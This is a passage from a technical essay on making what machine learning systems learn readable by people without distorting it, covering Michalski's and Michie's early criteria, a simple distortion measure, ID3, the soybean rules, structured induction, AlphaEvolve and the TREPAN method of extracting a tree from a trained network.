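# Expressing what machines learn in forms people can read, without distorting it

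## The demand that learning systems report what they learn in readable form

A machine learning system uses examples to form a rule, or an internal state that works like one, for sorting new cases. Since the 1980s, some researchers have wanted such systems to sort correctly and also to report what they have learned in a form that people can read and use. The computer scientists Ryszard Michalski and Donald Michie gave this demand its best-known early statements, Michalski in a postulate of 1983 and Michie in three criteria of 1988. Both worked with programs that produced rules or decision trees. The demand applies equally to neural networks, which store what they learn as large sets of numbers.

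The demand for readable reports is harder to meet than it sounds, because a concept can change when someone puts it into readable form. The language may have no way to express the concept, or the translation may drop part of it. A reader can also misread even an exact translation.

Suppose a program studies a few hundred garments, each labeled by someone who knows how to wash it, and learns to pick out the ones that need the gentle cycle. It has learned a concept, which is a rule or internal state that a learner uses to group cases. In the simplest case, a concept is a function that takes a garment and returns "yes" if it belongs to the group and "no" if it does not. Writing the concept down requires a representation language, which is a set of terms and a grammar for combining them. Here the terms might be fabric, weight and color, and the grammar might allow tests on these to be joined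 by "and" and "or". The program could then print this rule: use the gentle cycle if the fabric is silk, or if the fabric is wool and the weight is under 400 grams.

The language limits what the program can report. If the program also responds to how loose the garment's knit is, and the language has no term for knit, the printed rule will be slightly wrong however carefully the program writes it. Early researchers knew of the problem and often set it aside. *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning* (Porter, 1983) assumed that the description language was adequate for the concept. Clark and Niblett (1989) later designed the algorithm in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm* to produce simple, comprehensible rules in domains where the data might be noisy or the description language poor.

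### Readable and comprehensible

A text is readable if it consists of symbols that a person can read. It is comprehensible if a person who has studied it can apply the concept correctly to new cases. A text can easily be readable without being comprehensible. One example is a five-line logic program that Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) use as a sample test question in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. In words, X stands in the relation p to Y if X stands in the relation p1 to some Z, and Z stands in p1 to Y. X stands in p1 to Y if X is the father of Y, or if X is the mother of Y. John is Mary's father, and Mary is Harry's mother. The question is whether p holds between John and Harry.

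It does, since p means "grandparent". A reader who knew that word would have answered at once, but the program contains only p and p1, so the reader has to rebuild the meaning from the definitions. Muggleton and colleagues call a symbol public if it belongs to the background knowledge of everyone in a given group, and private otherwise. "Father" is public for almost any group, and p1 is private for all of them. Because comprehensibility depends on who is reading, they formally define a program's comprehensibility relative to a population, as the mean accuracy its members reach on new cases after briefly studying the program. They took the idea from school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions, some of which require inference.

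People can misunderstand a rule even when it uses familiar words. Everyone can read "wool" in the laundry rule, but a person who calls any thick sweater woolen will also apply the rule to acrylic ones.

### Michalski's comprehensibility postulate

Michalski, then at the University of Illinois, treated learning as a search through a space of symbolic descriptions. His 1983 comprehensibility postulate held that the results of machine induction (inferring a general rule from particular examples) should resemble the descriptions a human expert would give of the same cases. Under this postulate, the learner itself should produce readable results. The postulate does not provide for a later translation step.

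Michalski held to this aim for the rest of his career. Michalski and Kaufman (1997), in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*, again set the aim of producing knowledge in a form close to what an expert might produce. They allowed any combination of logical, mathematical, statistical and graphical descriptions, provided that a domain expert would find them easy to understand and interpret, a constraint they called the "principle of comprehensibility". They criticised the statistical tools of the day. A regression fits a curve to data points, and numerical taxonomy groups items by a similarity score, but neither describes the result qualitatively or explains why certain items belong together. A human analyst has to do that, and Michalski and Kaufman wanted the machine to do it. Michalski, Kaufman and colleagues (2006), in *Natural Induction and Conceptual Clustering*, called the aim "natural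 induction", meaning induction that expresses regularities in forms natural to people.

One of their methods shows how far the demand can reach into the learning itself. In ordinary clustering, the similarity of two objects A and B depends on the properties of A and B and on nothing else. Michalski and Kaufman replaced similarity with what they called conceptual cohesiveness:

Conceptual cohesiveness(A, B) = f(properties(A), properties(B), L, E)

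L is the language in which the system describes its groups, and E is the set of neighboring examples. Two points that lie close together can have low cohesiveness if they belong to different describable shapes, such as two ellipses that nearly touch. Such a program forms only groups it can describe in L, which protects the report from distortion but also limits the concepts the machine can form.

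The postulate requires learned descriptions to resemble an expert's, but it gives programmers no way to score one candidate rule against another, so programs needed a substitute criterion. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) recounts Michalski's observation in 1983 that the number of hypotheses may be unlimited, that a learner therefore needs a criterion for choosing among them, and that this criterion is typically simplicity. The minimum description length principle makes this criterion exact. Under it, the learner minimizes the complexity of the model plus the complexity of the data given the model, so a longer rule is preferred only if it shortens the list of exceptions by more than it lengthens the model.

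But a short rule may not be one an expert would give. Suppose that all the silk in the pile of laundry weighs under 400 grams and everything made of cotton or polyester weighs more. Then "gentle cycle if the weight is under 400 grams" sorts the pile correctly. This rule is shorter than the one about silk and wool, but no one who knew about washing clothes would give it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* quotes a 1960 warning by the philosopher H. R. Post against judging simplicity "solely on the linguistic form of the theory".

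The postulate requires results to resemble only the form of what experts already say, so a machine can still tell them something new. Michalski's group had produced rules for soybean diseases that a plant pathologist adopted in place of his own.

### Michie's expert systems and his three criteria

Michie drew the demand from commercial practice. He was director of research at the Turing Institute in Glasgow and worked on expert systems, programs that hold specialist knowledge and use it to give advice. The definition in Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, also requires such programs to explain and justify their decisions on demand. He wrote that a program that decides well but cannot explain itself "in terms to which the human expert can relate" might be very valuable software, but belonged to some other category, such as operations research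 or automatic control.

A practical problem motivated the definition. Engineers had been building expert systems by interviewing specialists, who were confident they could state the rules they worked by, and writing those rules down. Michie estimated that after nearly ten years, ten of these systems at most were earning money. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, had identified the cause as a bottleneck between what experts can do and what they can say. Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh tested skills of varying difficulty and found that the more complex the skill, the less of it an expert could put into words.

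Michie's remedy was to let experts teach by example, as they teach apprentices. The expert supplies sample decisions, and the machine induces rules from them and shows the rules on a screen. The expert then considers whether the rules make sense to her and whether she can check them mentally. If not, she edits them directly or, more often, supplies further examples until the parts she dislikes are corrected. The rules must be readable so that she can correct the machine before anyone relies on it. The expert also names the basic measurements that the program should take into account. Michie knew of no other source for these, and he found that specialists who could not state whole rules had no trouble naming the measurements, although they often named more than the rules needed.

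He saw a second use for readable rules. Rules that experts could understand and work with were a product in their own right, a better codification of the subject, even if no one ever ran them on a machine.

When a user questioned a decision, the expert systems that Michie described could display the chain of rules behind it, a method he called somewhat trivial but quite effective. Muggleton and colleagues report, however, that in 1983 William Clancey questioned whether a flat collection of if-then rules, like that of the medical program MYCIN, could hold expert knowledge adequately once people other than the author had to modify the rules or teach from them. Such people can read every rule but may not understand why the author wrote the rules that way.

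In 1988 Michie turned the demand into criteria for machine learning as a whole. Muggleton and colleagues set them out as follows.

- Weak: the system's predictions improve as it receives more data.
- Strong: the system also provides its hypotheses in symbolic form.
- Ultra-strong: the system also teaches the hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than a person who has studied the training data alone.

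The laundry program meets the weak criterion if it ruins fewer sweaters after a thousand garments than after a hundred. It meets the strong criterion by printing its rule. Testing the ultra-strong criterion requires a trial in which one group of people studies the printed rule and another studies the labeled garments. The program meets this criterion if the first group does better on garments that neither group has seen.

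The ultra-strong criterion differs from the strong one in requiring that results be comprehensible as well as readable, and writers on the subject often assume, without noticing, that readable results are comprehensible. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) deals with the branch of machine learning whose programs learn rules in formal logic. It observes that people can inspect such rules and concludes that the rules "therefore" provide transparency and comprehensibility. By Michie's standard, that conclusion is a hypothesis about readers, which could be false for a given set of rules and group of people.

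Michie had an idea of when people would fail to understand a program they could read. According to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), he described a "human window", a class of programs with the right balance of storage and computation for people to understand. A complete table of the right moves in a chess endgame requires almost no computation, but it falls outside the window because it may have millions of entries, too many for anyone to hold in mind. A very short program also falls outside if following it takes more steps than a person can carry out unaided.

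The ultra-strong criterion compares how well people classify new cases after studying the program's rule with how well they do after studying the garments. If those who study the rule get 75% right and those who study the garments get 60%, the program passes, even though its readers are wrong a quarter of the time. If the garments are so clear that both groups reach 95%, the program fails, even though nothing is wrong with its rule. So the criterion tests whether people learn more from the rule than from the garments, not how closely their concept matches the machine's.

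### How the definition of learning narrowed

Michie had placed machine learning on two independent axes, predictive accuracy and comprehensibility. Definitions from the 1990s tended to keep only accuracy. Muggleton and colleagues cite the one in Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook as an example, and say comprehensibility was dropped because, unlike accuracy, it had no agreed measure. In their view, the narrower definition ended up favoring statistical methods over symbolic ones. They add that most modern machine learning satisfies the weak criterion, while work on the strong one continued in inductive logic programming, their own branch. They say nobody had documented an attempt at the ultra-strong criterion before their trials.

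This account comes from researchers on the symbolic side and is probably incomplete, since statistical methods also gained ground because they predicted well. But it is right about measurement, because a field that scores its systems only by accuracy cannot reward them for being understandable.

Some researchers, such as the French computer scientist Yves Kodratoff, kept making this demand. In a 1990s lecture titled *The Comprehensibility Manifesto*, he argued that real applications in industry commonly require comprehensibility. The demand is still current in the automation of science. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, looks back to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical data. He lists the production of interpretable scientific conclusions among the themes that DENDRAL established and that remain central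 to AI for science. He also points out that deep neural networks often predict accurately without the explicit symbolic theories that scientists have traditionally favored. He considers one old problem unsolved: how a machine can transform its own representational language and invent concepts that its designers did not specify. A machine that did this would be harder to read, at least at first, because its new terms would be private in Muggleton and colleagues' sense.

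### Distortion, and how to count it

As long as a program learns in the same rules that it prints, its concept and its report are identical. Maarten van Someren proposed in 1995, as Muggleton and colleagues relate, that a system should have one component for solving problems and another for communicating, each with its own representation. Once there are two representations they can disagree, and the reader adds a third party to the disagreement. Three functions keep the parties apart:

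- c is the concept that the machine uses.
- t is the written version, read literally.
- h is the concept that the reader takes away.

Let d(f, g) be the share of cases on which two functions f and g give different answers. Distortion is any difference between the machine's concept and either the written version or the reader's concept. The distortion over the whole path is d(c, h), and it obeys a simple limit:

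d(c, h) ≤ d(c, t) + d(t, h)

If the machine agreed with the text about a garment, and the text agreed with the reader, then the machine and the reader would agree too. So wherever they disagree, at least one of the two steps went wrong, and the number of garments they disagree on cannot exceed the errors of both steps added together. This argument is a convenient way to keep track of where a concept changed, not a published theorem about learning systems.

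For example, the laundry program and its printed rule disagree on 40 of 1,000 garments, or 4%. These are loosely knitted cotton sweaters, which the program sends to the gentle cycle although the rule does not mention them. The reader and the rule disagree on 100 garments, or 10%. If the two groups do not overlap, the reader disagrees with the program on 140 garments, or 14%. But the reader may know from experience that loose cotton knits need care, and wash them gently even though the rule does not ask for it. If all 40 sweaters are among the reader's 100 departures from the rule, the reader agrees with the program on them by accident, and only 60 disagreements remain, or 6%. Depending on the overlap, the total always lies between 6% and 14%.

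For concepts with yes-or-no answers there is an exact version. Let b be the share of cases on which the text differs from both the machine and the reader. Then

d(c, h) = d(c, t) + d(t, h) − 2b

In the example, b can be anything from 0 to 4%. If the two kinds of error are independent, b is 4% of 10%, or 0.4%, and the total is 13.2%. With more than two possible answers, two errors on the same case need not cancel, so the exact formula no longer holds, but the total still lies between 6% and 14%.

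Researchers usually measure one step at a time, so a high score on one step doesn't show how well the other went. Fidelity is the share of cases in which a readable version gives the same answer as the model it describes. It equals 1 − d(c, t), which is 96% here. A comprehension test of the kind Muggleton and colleagues define scores readers against the text, so it estimates 1 − d(t, h), which is 90% here.

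None of these figures measures whether the machine is right. Michalski and Kaufman showed that kind of error in diagrams with one cell for every combination of attribute values. By comparing the target concept with the learned one, they could see an "error area", the cells that the learned concept gets wrong. Distortion is a separate error, a difference between what the machine learned and what a reader understands from the text, so a reader who understands a mistaken machine perfectly will repeat its mistakes.

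To calculate d, the distance between two concepts, someone must also decide which cases to count and how often each occurs. An example in the same chapter shows why. In a demonstration system called EMERALD, a robot figure belongs to Class 1 if its jacket is red, green or blue and its head is round or octagonal, or if its jacket is yellow and its head is square. The rules mention four jacket colors and three head shapes, which makes twelve combinations, seven of them in Class 1. A reader who forgets the rule about yellow jackets misclassifies one combination in twelve, an error of about 8% if all are equally common. If half the robots in a group have yellow jackets and square heads, the error is 50%.

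Two versions of a concept can therefore agree on every case seen so far and still differ on new kinds of cases. Fürnkranz (2017), in *On the Understandability of Rule Learning*, separates discriminative rules, which distinguish one category quickly from others and typically need only a few properties, from characteristic rules, which cover all the properties that are representative of a category. A discriminative rule depends on what the alternatives happened to be. "Under 400 grams" was enough to pick out the gentle wash in the laundry pile because nothing else in the pile was light. On those garments, the distance between this rule and the rule about silk and wool is zero, and it might well stay zero for a thousand more garments from the same household. The two rules would disagree about a polyester scarf weighing less than 400 grams, because only the weight rule would put it in the gentle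 wash.

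## Learning directly in a language people can read

The simplest way to avoid translation errors is to give the learner a readable language to learn in, such as attribute tests or if-then rules, so that nothing has to be translated. The learner then searches only among concepts it can write in that language. Most symbolic learning programs of the 1970s and 1980s worked this way. Their printouts were usually readable, but some baffled the experts who were supposed to check them, and others didn't match what the program did when it ran.

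### How ID3 builds a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. The psychologist Earl Hunt published a method for learning such trees from examples in 1966, and Michie thought computer scientists had overlooked it because Hunt belonged to another profession. Ross Quinlan had assisted Hunt as a doctoral student in Sydney. While visiting Stanford in 1978, Quinlan tried an exercise that Michie had set for a graduate class, and his solution grew into ID3. In the mid-1980s, Michie described ID3 as the basis of every commercially viable induction system.

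ID3 starts with a set of labeled cases and a fixed list of attributes. At each step it picks the attribute that leaves the least uncertainty about the label. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

H(S) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here S is a set of cases and pᵢ is the share of them that carry label i. Entropy is 0 if all the cases have the same label, and 1 bit if two labels are equally common. Splitting S by an attribute A produces one subset Sᵥ for each value v, and the entropy that remains is the average over the subsets, weighted by size:

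H(S | A) = Σᵥ (|Sᵥ| / |S|) · H(Sᵥ)

A table in TechTarget's *Simple data mining examples and datasets* works well as an exercise. It lists the outlook, temperature, humidity and wind for fourteen days, and whether play went ahead on each. Play went ahead on nine of them, so the entropy before any split is 0.940 bits. The four possible splits compare as follows.

| Attribute | Days with play / without play, by value | Entropy left | Reduction |
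|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook | sunny 2/3, overcast 4/0, rainy 3/2 | 0.694 | 0.247 |
| Humidity | high 3/4, normal 6/1 | 0.788 | 0.152 |
| Wind | calm 6/2, windy 3/3 | 0.892 | 0.048 |
| Temperature | hot 2/2, mild 4/2, cool 3/1 | 0.911 | 0.029 |

ID3 therefore tests outlook first. The overcast days need no further test, since play went ahead on all of them. The program repeats the calculation for the five sunny days and finds that humidity separates them perfectly. Wind does the same for the five rainy days. The finished tree is equivalent to the rule "play if it is overcast, or sunny with normal humidity, or rainy and calm." ID3 leaves temperature out of the tree, just as it drops the superfluous measurements that experts tend to suggest.

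When there are many cases, ID3 builds its tree from a small working set and then tests it on the rest. It discards the cases the tree gets right and saves the exceptions. Once it has enough exceptions, it adds them to the working set, throws the tree away and builds a new one from scratch. A hard problem could take 19 or 20 rounds. Michie noted that starting over shocks many people, who would rather patch a theory than abandon it.

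If the working set is the first four days in the weather table (two sunny days without play, then an overcast and a rainy day with play), outlook alone classifies them correctly. The resulting tree fails on four of the other ten days. When ID3 adds those four and starts again, wind leaves less entropy than outlook (0.811 against 0.844), so the new tree tests wind first. A person who had learned the old tree would have to start again too. Bloomfield's *Capturing expertise by rule induction* reports the same instability in Expert-Ease, a commercial program of this family. A single extra example could sometimes produce a tree that looked substantially different and tested attributes the old one had ignored.

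### The soybean rules

The best-known early success came from Michalski's group at Illinois, whose AQ programs produce if-then rules instead of trees. For each class, AQ looks for combinations of conditions that together cover every example of the class and no example of any other. According to Michie, the group gave AQ 307 cases of diseased soybean plants, each described by 35 attributes and labeled with one of 19 diseases. The induced rules made one mistake on 376 new cases, an accuracy of over 99%. The rules the group got by interviewing the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen reached 83%. Jacobsen worked hard on his rules and raised this to 93%, then adopted the machine's rules as his reference.

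Michie's percentages do not match the ones that Michalski's group later published. He credits them to Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen (1976), *An Application of Variable-Valued Logic to Inductive Learning*. *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983) treats a more detailed comparison from 1980 as a separate study with new material and several experts. The abstract of one 1980 paper, reprinted in a journal as *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1999), claims that the induced rules did better on a few hundred cases but gives no percentages.

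The fullest figures are in a 1983 article by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*. On 340 cases, the system's top diagnosis was correct 97.6% of the time with induced rules and 71.8% with rules from experts. The system could offer several diagnoses at once, and if any correct one counts, the scores are 100% and 96.9%, which cuts the induced rules' lead from about 26 points to about 3. These figures probably describe the 1980 trial, since Tan and Schlimmer (1988), in *Large Soybean Database*, name a 1980 paper as the source of the public data and list a later study that also had 340 test cases.

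Contrary to what Michie's account suggests, the AQ program in the 1980 comparison did not learn from examples alone. *Classification Accuracy* (Ben-David and Mandel, 1995) points out that it had also received background knowledge from experts. The results are also hard to check. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) reports a note by Marion Edwards, who tried the experts' rules on the public data and could not reproduce the published scores. She found 144 plants recorded as having a normal stem but also as having fallen over, and concluded that someone had probably reversed a yes/no code. Her copy was evidently not the data the group had used.

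The 1983 article prints one induced rule, for a disease called purple seed stain. The rule has two alternative sets of conditions. The first has eight, including minor severity, normal plant height, and abnormal seeds that are purple and of normal size. The second has three: normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size. A grower can read both, but may be surprised that the second omits the color the disease is named after. Presumably the three conditions were enough to tell this disease from the others in the examples.

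The system, PLANT/ds, also applied the rule differently from how a reader would. A reader takes "and" to mean that every condition must hold, but PLANT/ds averaged the conditions, scoring 1 for each that held and 0 for each that clearly failed. It combined the two alternatives' scores, a and b, as a + b − ab, and considered a diagnosis if the result exceeded 0.8. If a plant fit both alternatives except that its seeds were too small, the rule read literally would exclude it, because both alternatives require seeds of normal size. PLANT/ds would score the alternatives 7/8 and 2/3, combine these to about 0.96, and list purple seed stain among its diagnoses.

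So text can distort what a machine has learned even when both use the same symbols. In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* (1986), Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues based a method on the idea that a concept's meaning can be divided between its written form and the procedure that interprets it, so a reader needs both to understand the machine's concept.

### A chess tree that no chess player could follow

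Quinlan's best-known test of ID3 concerned a chess endgame, king and rook against king and knight. The task was to decide whether the rook's side, moving first, could force checkmate or the capture of the knight on its second move. Chess masters can take half a minute to classify such a position and occasionally get it wrong. Quinlan worked out 49 attributes and gave 715 positions to ID3, which produced an accurate tree with 177 nodes in 34 seconds. The tree ran five times faster than the best conventional program he could write for the task, which had taken him months.

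Michie stressed that a chess master who looked at the tree could understand no part of it. His laboratory found the same problem with other chess material, and industrial associates found it in circuit-board fault finding and process control. He thought such opacity was tolerable in some software, but he was alarmed at the prospect of it in nuclear power stations or missile warning systems.

Every node in the tree tested an attribute that Quinlan had defined himself, so the individual tests were as readable as the soybean rules. But ID3 picks each test by how well it divides the cases remaining at that point, not by whether it belongs with the tests around it. A chess player who tries to follow a branch may therefore meet fragments of several chess ideas in an order that doesn't help explain any of them. The soybean program had a separate rule for each disease, which a pathologist could check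 against what he knew of that disease. Even so, Shapiro rated the transparency of the soybean rules as reasonable but not ideal.

### Structured induction

Shapiro's remedy, developed at Edinburgh, was to have the expert divide the problem before the machine learned anything. The expert first names the questions that settle the main problem, such as whether the pawn can outrun the enemy king. She then supplies examples described with these questions as attributes, and ID3 induces a small tree from them. If the answer to a question is hard to compute, she treats that question as a new problem with its own questions and examples. The result is a hierarchy of small trees, each with a name the expert chose.

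Shapiro divided the chess endgame of king and pawn against king into five subproblems under one top-level tree. One dealt with pawns that could run for promotion unaided, and another with pawns on the edge of the board. A harder endgame, with a rook opposing a white pawn one step from promotion, needed nine trees on four levels. Some of these dealt with double attacks, threatened checkmates and skewers, in which a piece attacks one enemy piece through another. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, supplied examples. Shapiro also induced trees for the same endgame without the hierarchy, and obtained 50 that were entirely correct. The structured solution was entirely correct too, so the hierarchy made it easier to understand but no more accurate.

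The structure gives the expert the extra work of stating how the problem divides, which is the kind of thing experts find hard to articulate. But naming a dozen useful questions is easier than stating every rule. Shapiro estimated that interviews usually yield one working rule per person per day. The expert also finds her own vocabulary in the result, an advantage that a newcomer to chess would not have.

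Stephen Muggleton built the method into a programming language, which became the commercial product RuleMaster. It was used to build WILLARD, which forecast severe thunderstorms in the central United States. WILLARD had thirty modules, each containing a single induced rule, in a hierarchy about four levels deep. Its builders used about 140 examples, fewer than five per module, although some nine million situations were possible. Dividing the problem into modules makes it possible to use so few examples, because twenty-three yes/no attributes considered together have more than eight million combinations, while a module that uses only three has eight. Michie reports that WILLARD compared favorably with the national forecasting center over "a number of test cases", but doesn't give the number.

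Dividing a problem into concepts that people recognize can also save computing. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* compares ways of programming the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. A complete table of moves, which here has about four million entries, is at one extreme, and a short program that searches every line of play is at the other. Both fall outside Michie's human window. Programs that use chess concepts, for example by dividing the endgame into subgames with their own goals, fall in between. They argue that if one has to pay for both memory and speed, the cheapest program is likely to be one of these intermediate ones. They concede that any modern computer could run all the reasonable candidates, so the saving no longer matters much in practice.

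### When the vocabulary is too poor

Structured induction works because a person supplies good terms. Bloomfield used ten points on a plane to show what happens without them. Each point had an x value, a y value and a label for whether it lay on the line y = x. The points (1, 1), (3, 3), (6, 6) and (10, 10) were on the line, and the other six, such as (6, 7) and (8, 9), were not.

Expert-Ease did not find the rule because it could compare x and y with numbers but not with each other. Instead, it divided the plane into rectangles and labeled each one "yes" or "no". These rectangles classify the training points correctly but misclassify some other points. For example, (10, 10) is the only training point with x above 9, so a tree could separate it with that one test. The tree would then also classify (10, 0) as on the line.

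More examples make the patches smaller but never give the tree a way to express y = x. A rectangle that contains both (3, 3) and (6, 6) also contains (3, 6), which is off the line, so an error-free "yes" patch can hold only one point of the line. If x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 10, an exact tree needs eleven such patches, and with a hundred possible values it needs a hundred. A reader might inspect all of them and still not be certain that the rule is y = x, because in a sense the tree has only listed the cases and not learned the rule.

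The reply by Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, was brief. If someone adds an attribute that is true when x = y and false otherwise, the program finds the exact rule at once. No rule can exceed the power of its description language, they wrote, and this holds for handwritten rules as well. They added that induction helps experts notice where an attribute is missing. (Michie declared that he was a director of the company behind Expert-Ease.)

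They are right about the logic, but much of Bloomfield's point still holds, because a person who thinks of adding "x = y" has already discovered the concept and the machine only has to confirm it. Bloomfield's other example is harder to dismiss. For convex polyhedra such as the cube, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. A program that can test only one of these counts at a time will never produce that formula, and mathematicians had to think of combining them.

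### Letting the machine invent its terms

A program can take over part of this work. AQ15 could use background rules to generate new attributes, including arithmetic functions of the original variables. Given a rule that defines d as x − y, it could state Bloomfield's concept as d = 0. People still had to write the background rules, so the program could combine only the variables they had thought to include.

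A predicate is a property or relation that a logical rule can refer to. Predicate invention goes further by letting the learner introduce and define a predicate that nobody gave it. Suppose a program is given only "father" and "mother" and has to learn "grandparent". It needs four rules: father's father, father's mother, mother's father and mother's mother. If it invents p1, the father-or-mother relation from Muggleton and colleagues' test question, it needs only three: two to define p1 and one that applies it twice in a row. For great-grandparents, it needs eight rules without p1 and still three with it. Designing a learner to favor short programs therefore makes it more likely to invent "parent".

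One way to organize the search is to give the learner templates for rules, such as "P holds between X and Z if Q holds between X and Y and R holds between Y and Z". The learner replaces Q and R with relations it knows or with a new symbol. If it uses a new symbol, it then searches for a definition of that symbol that makes the whole program fit the examples, and keeps the symbol only if it finds one.

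This is the automatic counterpart of Shapiro's subproblems, except that nobody has chosen the names. Experiments with readers are needed to find out whether people recognize that p1 means "parent".

### Does a readable language cost accuracy?

A common objection to this approach is that the world may not fit rules that people can read, so a learner restricted to such rules will predict less well than an unrestricted one. The soybean study does not answer this objection, though people often take it as a reply, because it only compared two sets of readable rules. The machine's rules were better than the expert's, but an unreadable model might have done better still.

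Ben-David and Mandel compared a neural network with a symbolic learner, OLM, on a small scale. Students graded about 95 imaginary lecturers on average, each described by four attributes, and then wrote down the rules they thought they had followed. For each of the fourteen students who finished both parts, the researchers trained both learners on 70% of the grades and tested them on the rest. The network's mean squared error was 0.319 and OLM's was 0.551, a statistically significant difference, and the network did better for eleven of the students. The students' own rules did far worse, at 1.269. But OLM is only one symbolic method. Ordinary regression, whose equation people can read, had an error of 0.533, which was not significantly different from the network's.

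Readable rules did better in the medical trials of AQ15. In lymphography, the program was right in about 82% of cases at best, against an estimated 85% for specialists. In predicting the recurrence of breast cancer, it reached 68%, while five specialists averaged 64%. Michalski and colleagues got these figures with severely shortened rules. They kept only the most representative combination of conditions for each class, and when no rule fitted a case, the program used the closest match. This cut the breast cancer rules from 160 conditions to 7 and raised accuracy by two percentage points.

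The same shortening reduced accuracy from 39% to 29% in a third domain, locating the primary tumor among 22 possible sites. The data had no strong patterns, and each combination of conditions in the full rules covered only about two patients. A milder cut, which removed only the combinations that uniquely accounted for a single patient, raised accuracy to 41%, close to the 42% of cancer specialists. Shortening rules does no harm when it removes noise, but it can also remove the few real patterns a learner has found. Some of the short rules' accuracy also came from the matching procedure, which holds part of the concept but does not appear in the printed text.

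A comparison by Thrun, Kreuziger and colleagues (1991) suggests that a program's vocabulary matters more for accuracy than whether its results are readable. They ran many learning programs on three artificial problems about robots, each described by six attributes. In one problem, a robot belonged to the class if exactly two of its attributes had their first listed value. Neural networks classified all the test robots correctly, while ID3, which tests only one attribute at a time, classified about 68% correctly. But AQ17-DCI, a descendant of AQ15 that constructed new attributes from the data, also scored 100%. Once a program has an attribute for the number of attributes with their first value, it can state the concept in one short line.

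The objection is therefore strongest where nobody knows the right terms. A table of medical measurements already consists of quantities that doctors found worth recording, and readable rules over them can do well. The pixels of a photograph were not selected this way, and no one has written a short rule over them that recognizes a cat. The neural networks that do recognize cats build their own intermediate features, which have no names.

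### Sparse trees and evolved programs

Some of the drawbacks of readable models came from the way programs searched for them. ID3 greedily picks the best attribute at each step and never revises that choice. Suppose x and y are each 0 or 1, and the concept is again x = y. Testing either attribute alone leaves the entropy at one bit, so neither test appears useful, and ID3 will first test an irrelevant attribute that matches the labels slightly by chance. The tree then grows larger than it needs to be, though a program that looks two steps ahead finds the small tree.

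Looking ahead at every split takes too long on large problems, because the number of possible trees grows exponentially with depth. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) showed that it is enough to search thoroughly near the top of the tree and greedily near the bottom. This method ran orders of magnitude faster than exact optimization and lost very little accuracy. It can also collect many trees that are almost equally good, so an expert can choose one that makes sense to her. Cynthia Rudin, one of the method's developers, has long argued that high-stakes decisions call for readable models instead of explanations of opaque ones.

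Other researchers have replaced trees with program code, which can express far more. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The system produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The researchers preferred this approach to a neural network partly because engineers could interpret and debug the code.

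That rule is only a few lines long. Let c be the processor capacity a job needs divided by what a machine has free, and let m be the same ratio for memory. The rule gives priority to the machine with the smallest value of c + m + c/m + m/c. With a little algebra, a reader can see why this might work. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule steers jobs away from machines where they would use up one resource and leave much of the other unused.

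Some of the system's output is harder to follow. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best for such matrices. It did this by evolving a program that searches for multiplication methods. An engineer can read that program line by line, but the method it found is a large table of coefficients, and the code does not show why the table works.

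People have nevertheless learned from evolved code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used an earlier system of this kind on a problem in combinatorics. When they read one of the programs, they noticed a symmetry in how it treated its inputs, so they built that symmetry into the next search and got a better result. The pattern would have been much harder to see in a list of numbers with the same score.

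Code from a language model has an advantage over p1 because its variables usually have English names and often comments. But the automatic test only runs the program, so a program with a variable called "balance" that measures something else gets the same score as one where the name is accurate. Nothing in the search corrects the misleading name, and a reader who trusts it may misunderstand a program she would have understood correctly with no names at all.

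## Translating a trained model into rules, trees or code

When a model restricted to a readable language is too inaccurate, a developer can instead train whatever kind of model predicts best and have a second program write a readable imitation of it, called a surrogate. The model can then use features that have no names, because people read the surrogate instead. This adds a translation step that ID3 and AQ did not need. Researchers usually score the translation by its fidelity, the share of cases on which the model and surrogate agree, which is 1 − d(c, t) in the earlier notation.

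### How TREPAN turns a network into a tree

TREPAN, published in 1996, is a well-known early program for translating a trained network into a tree. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* treats this translation as a learning problem, where the concept to learn is the function the network computes.

TREPAN has an advantage over ordinary tree learners, which have a fixed supply of labeled cases. If four yes/no tests in a row each divide 300 patients evenly, about 19 patients are left on each branch, too few to choose the next test reliably. TREPAN can generate as many more cases as it needs, because the network can label any case it is given.

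1. It runs the network on all the training cases and replaces their original labels with the network's answers. From then on the tree's target is the network's behavior, mistakes included.
2. It chooses which node of the tree to expand next. Each node n gets the score reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach(n) is the share of all cases that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. The product is the share of all cases that the tree gets wrong at that node, so TREPAN works first where it can gain the most fidelity.
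3. It gathers at least 1,000 cases for choosing the node's test. If too few training cases reach the node, it generates new ones that satisfy every test on the path from the top of the tree, and runs the network on them.
4. It finds the best single test, using a variant of ID3's entropy measure. It then tries adding conditions one at a time, so the final test may take the form "at least m of these n conditions".
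5. It stops expanding a node once it is 95% confident that at least 95% of the cases arriving there get the same answer from the network. It stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests.

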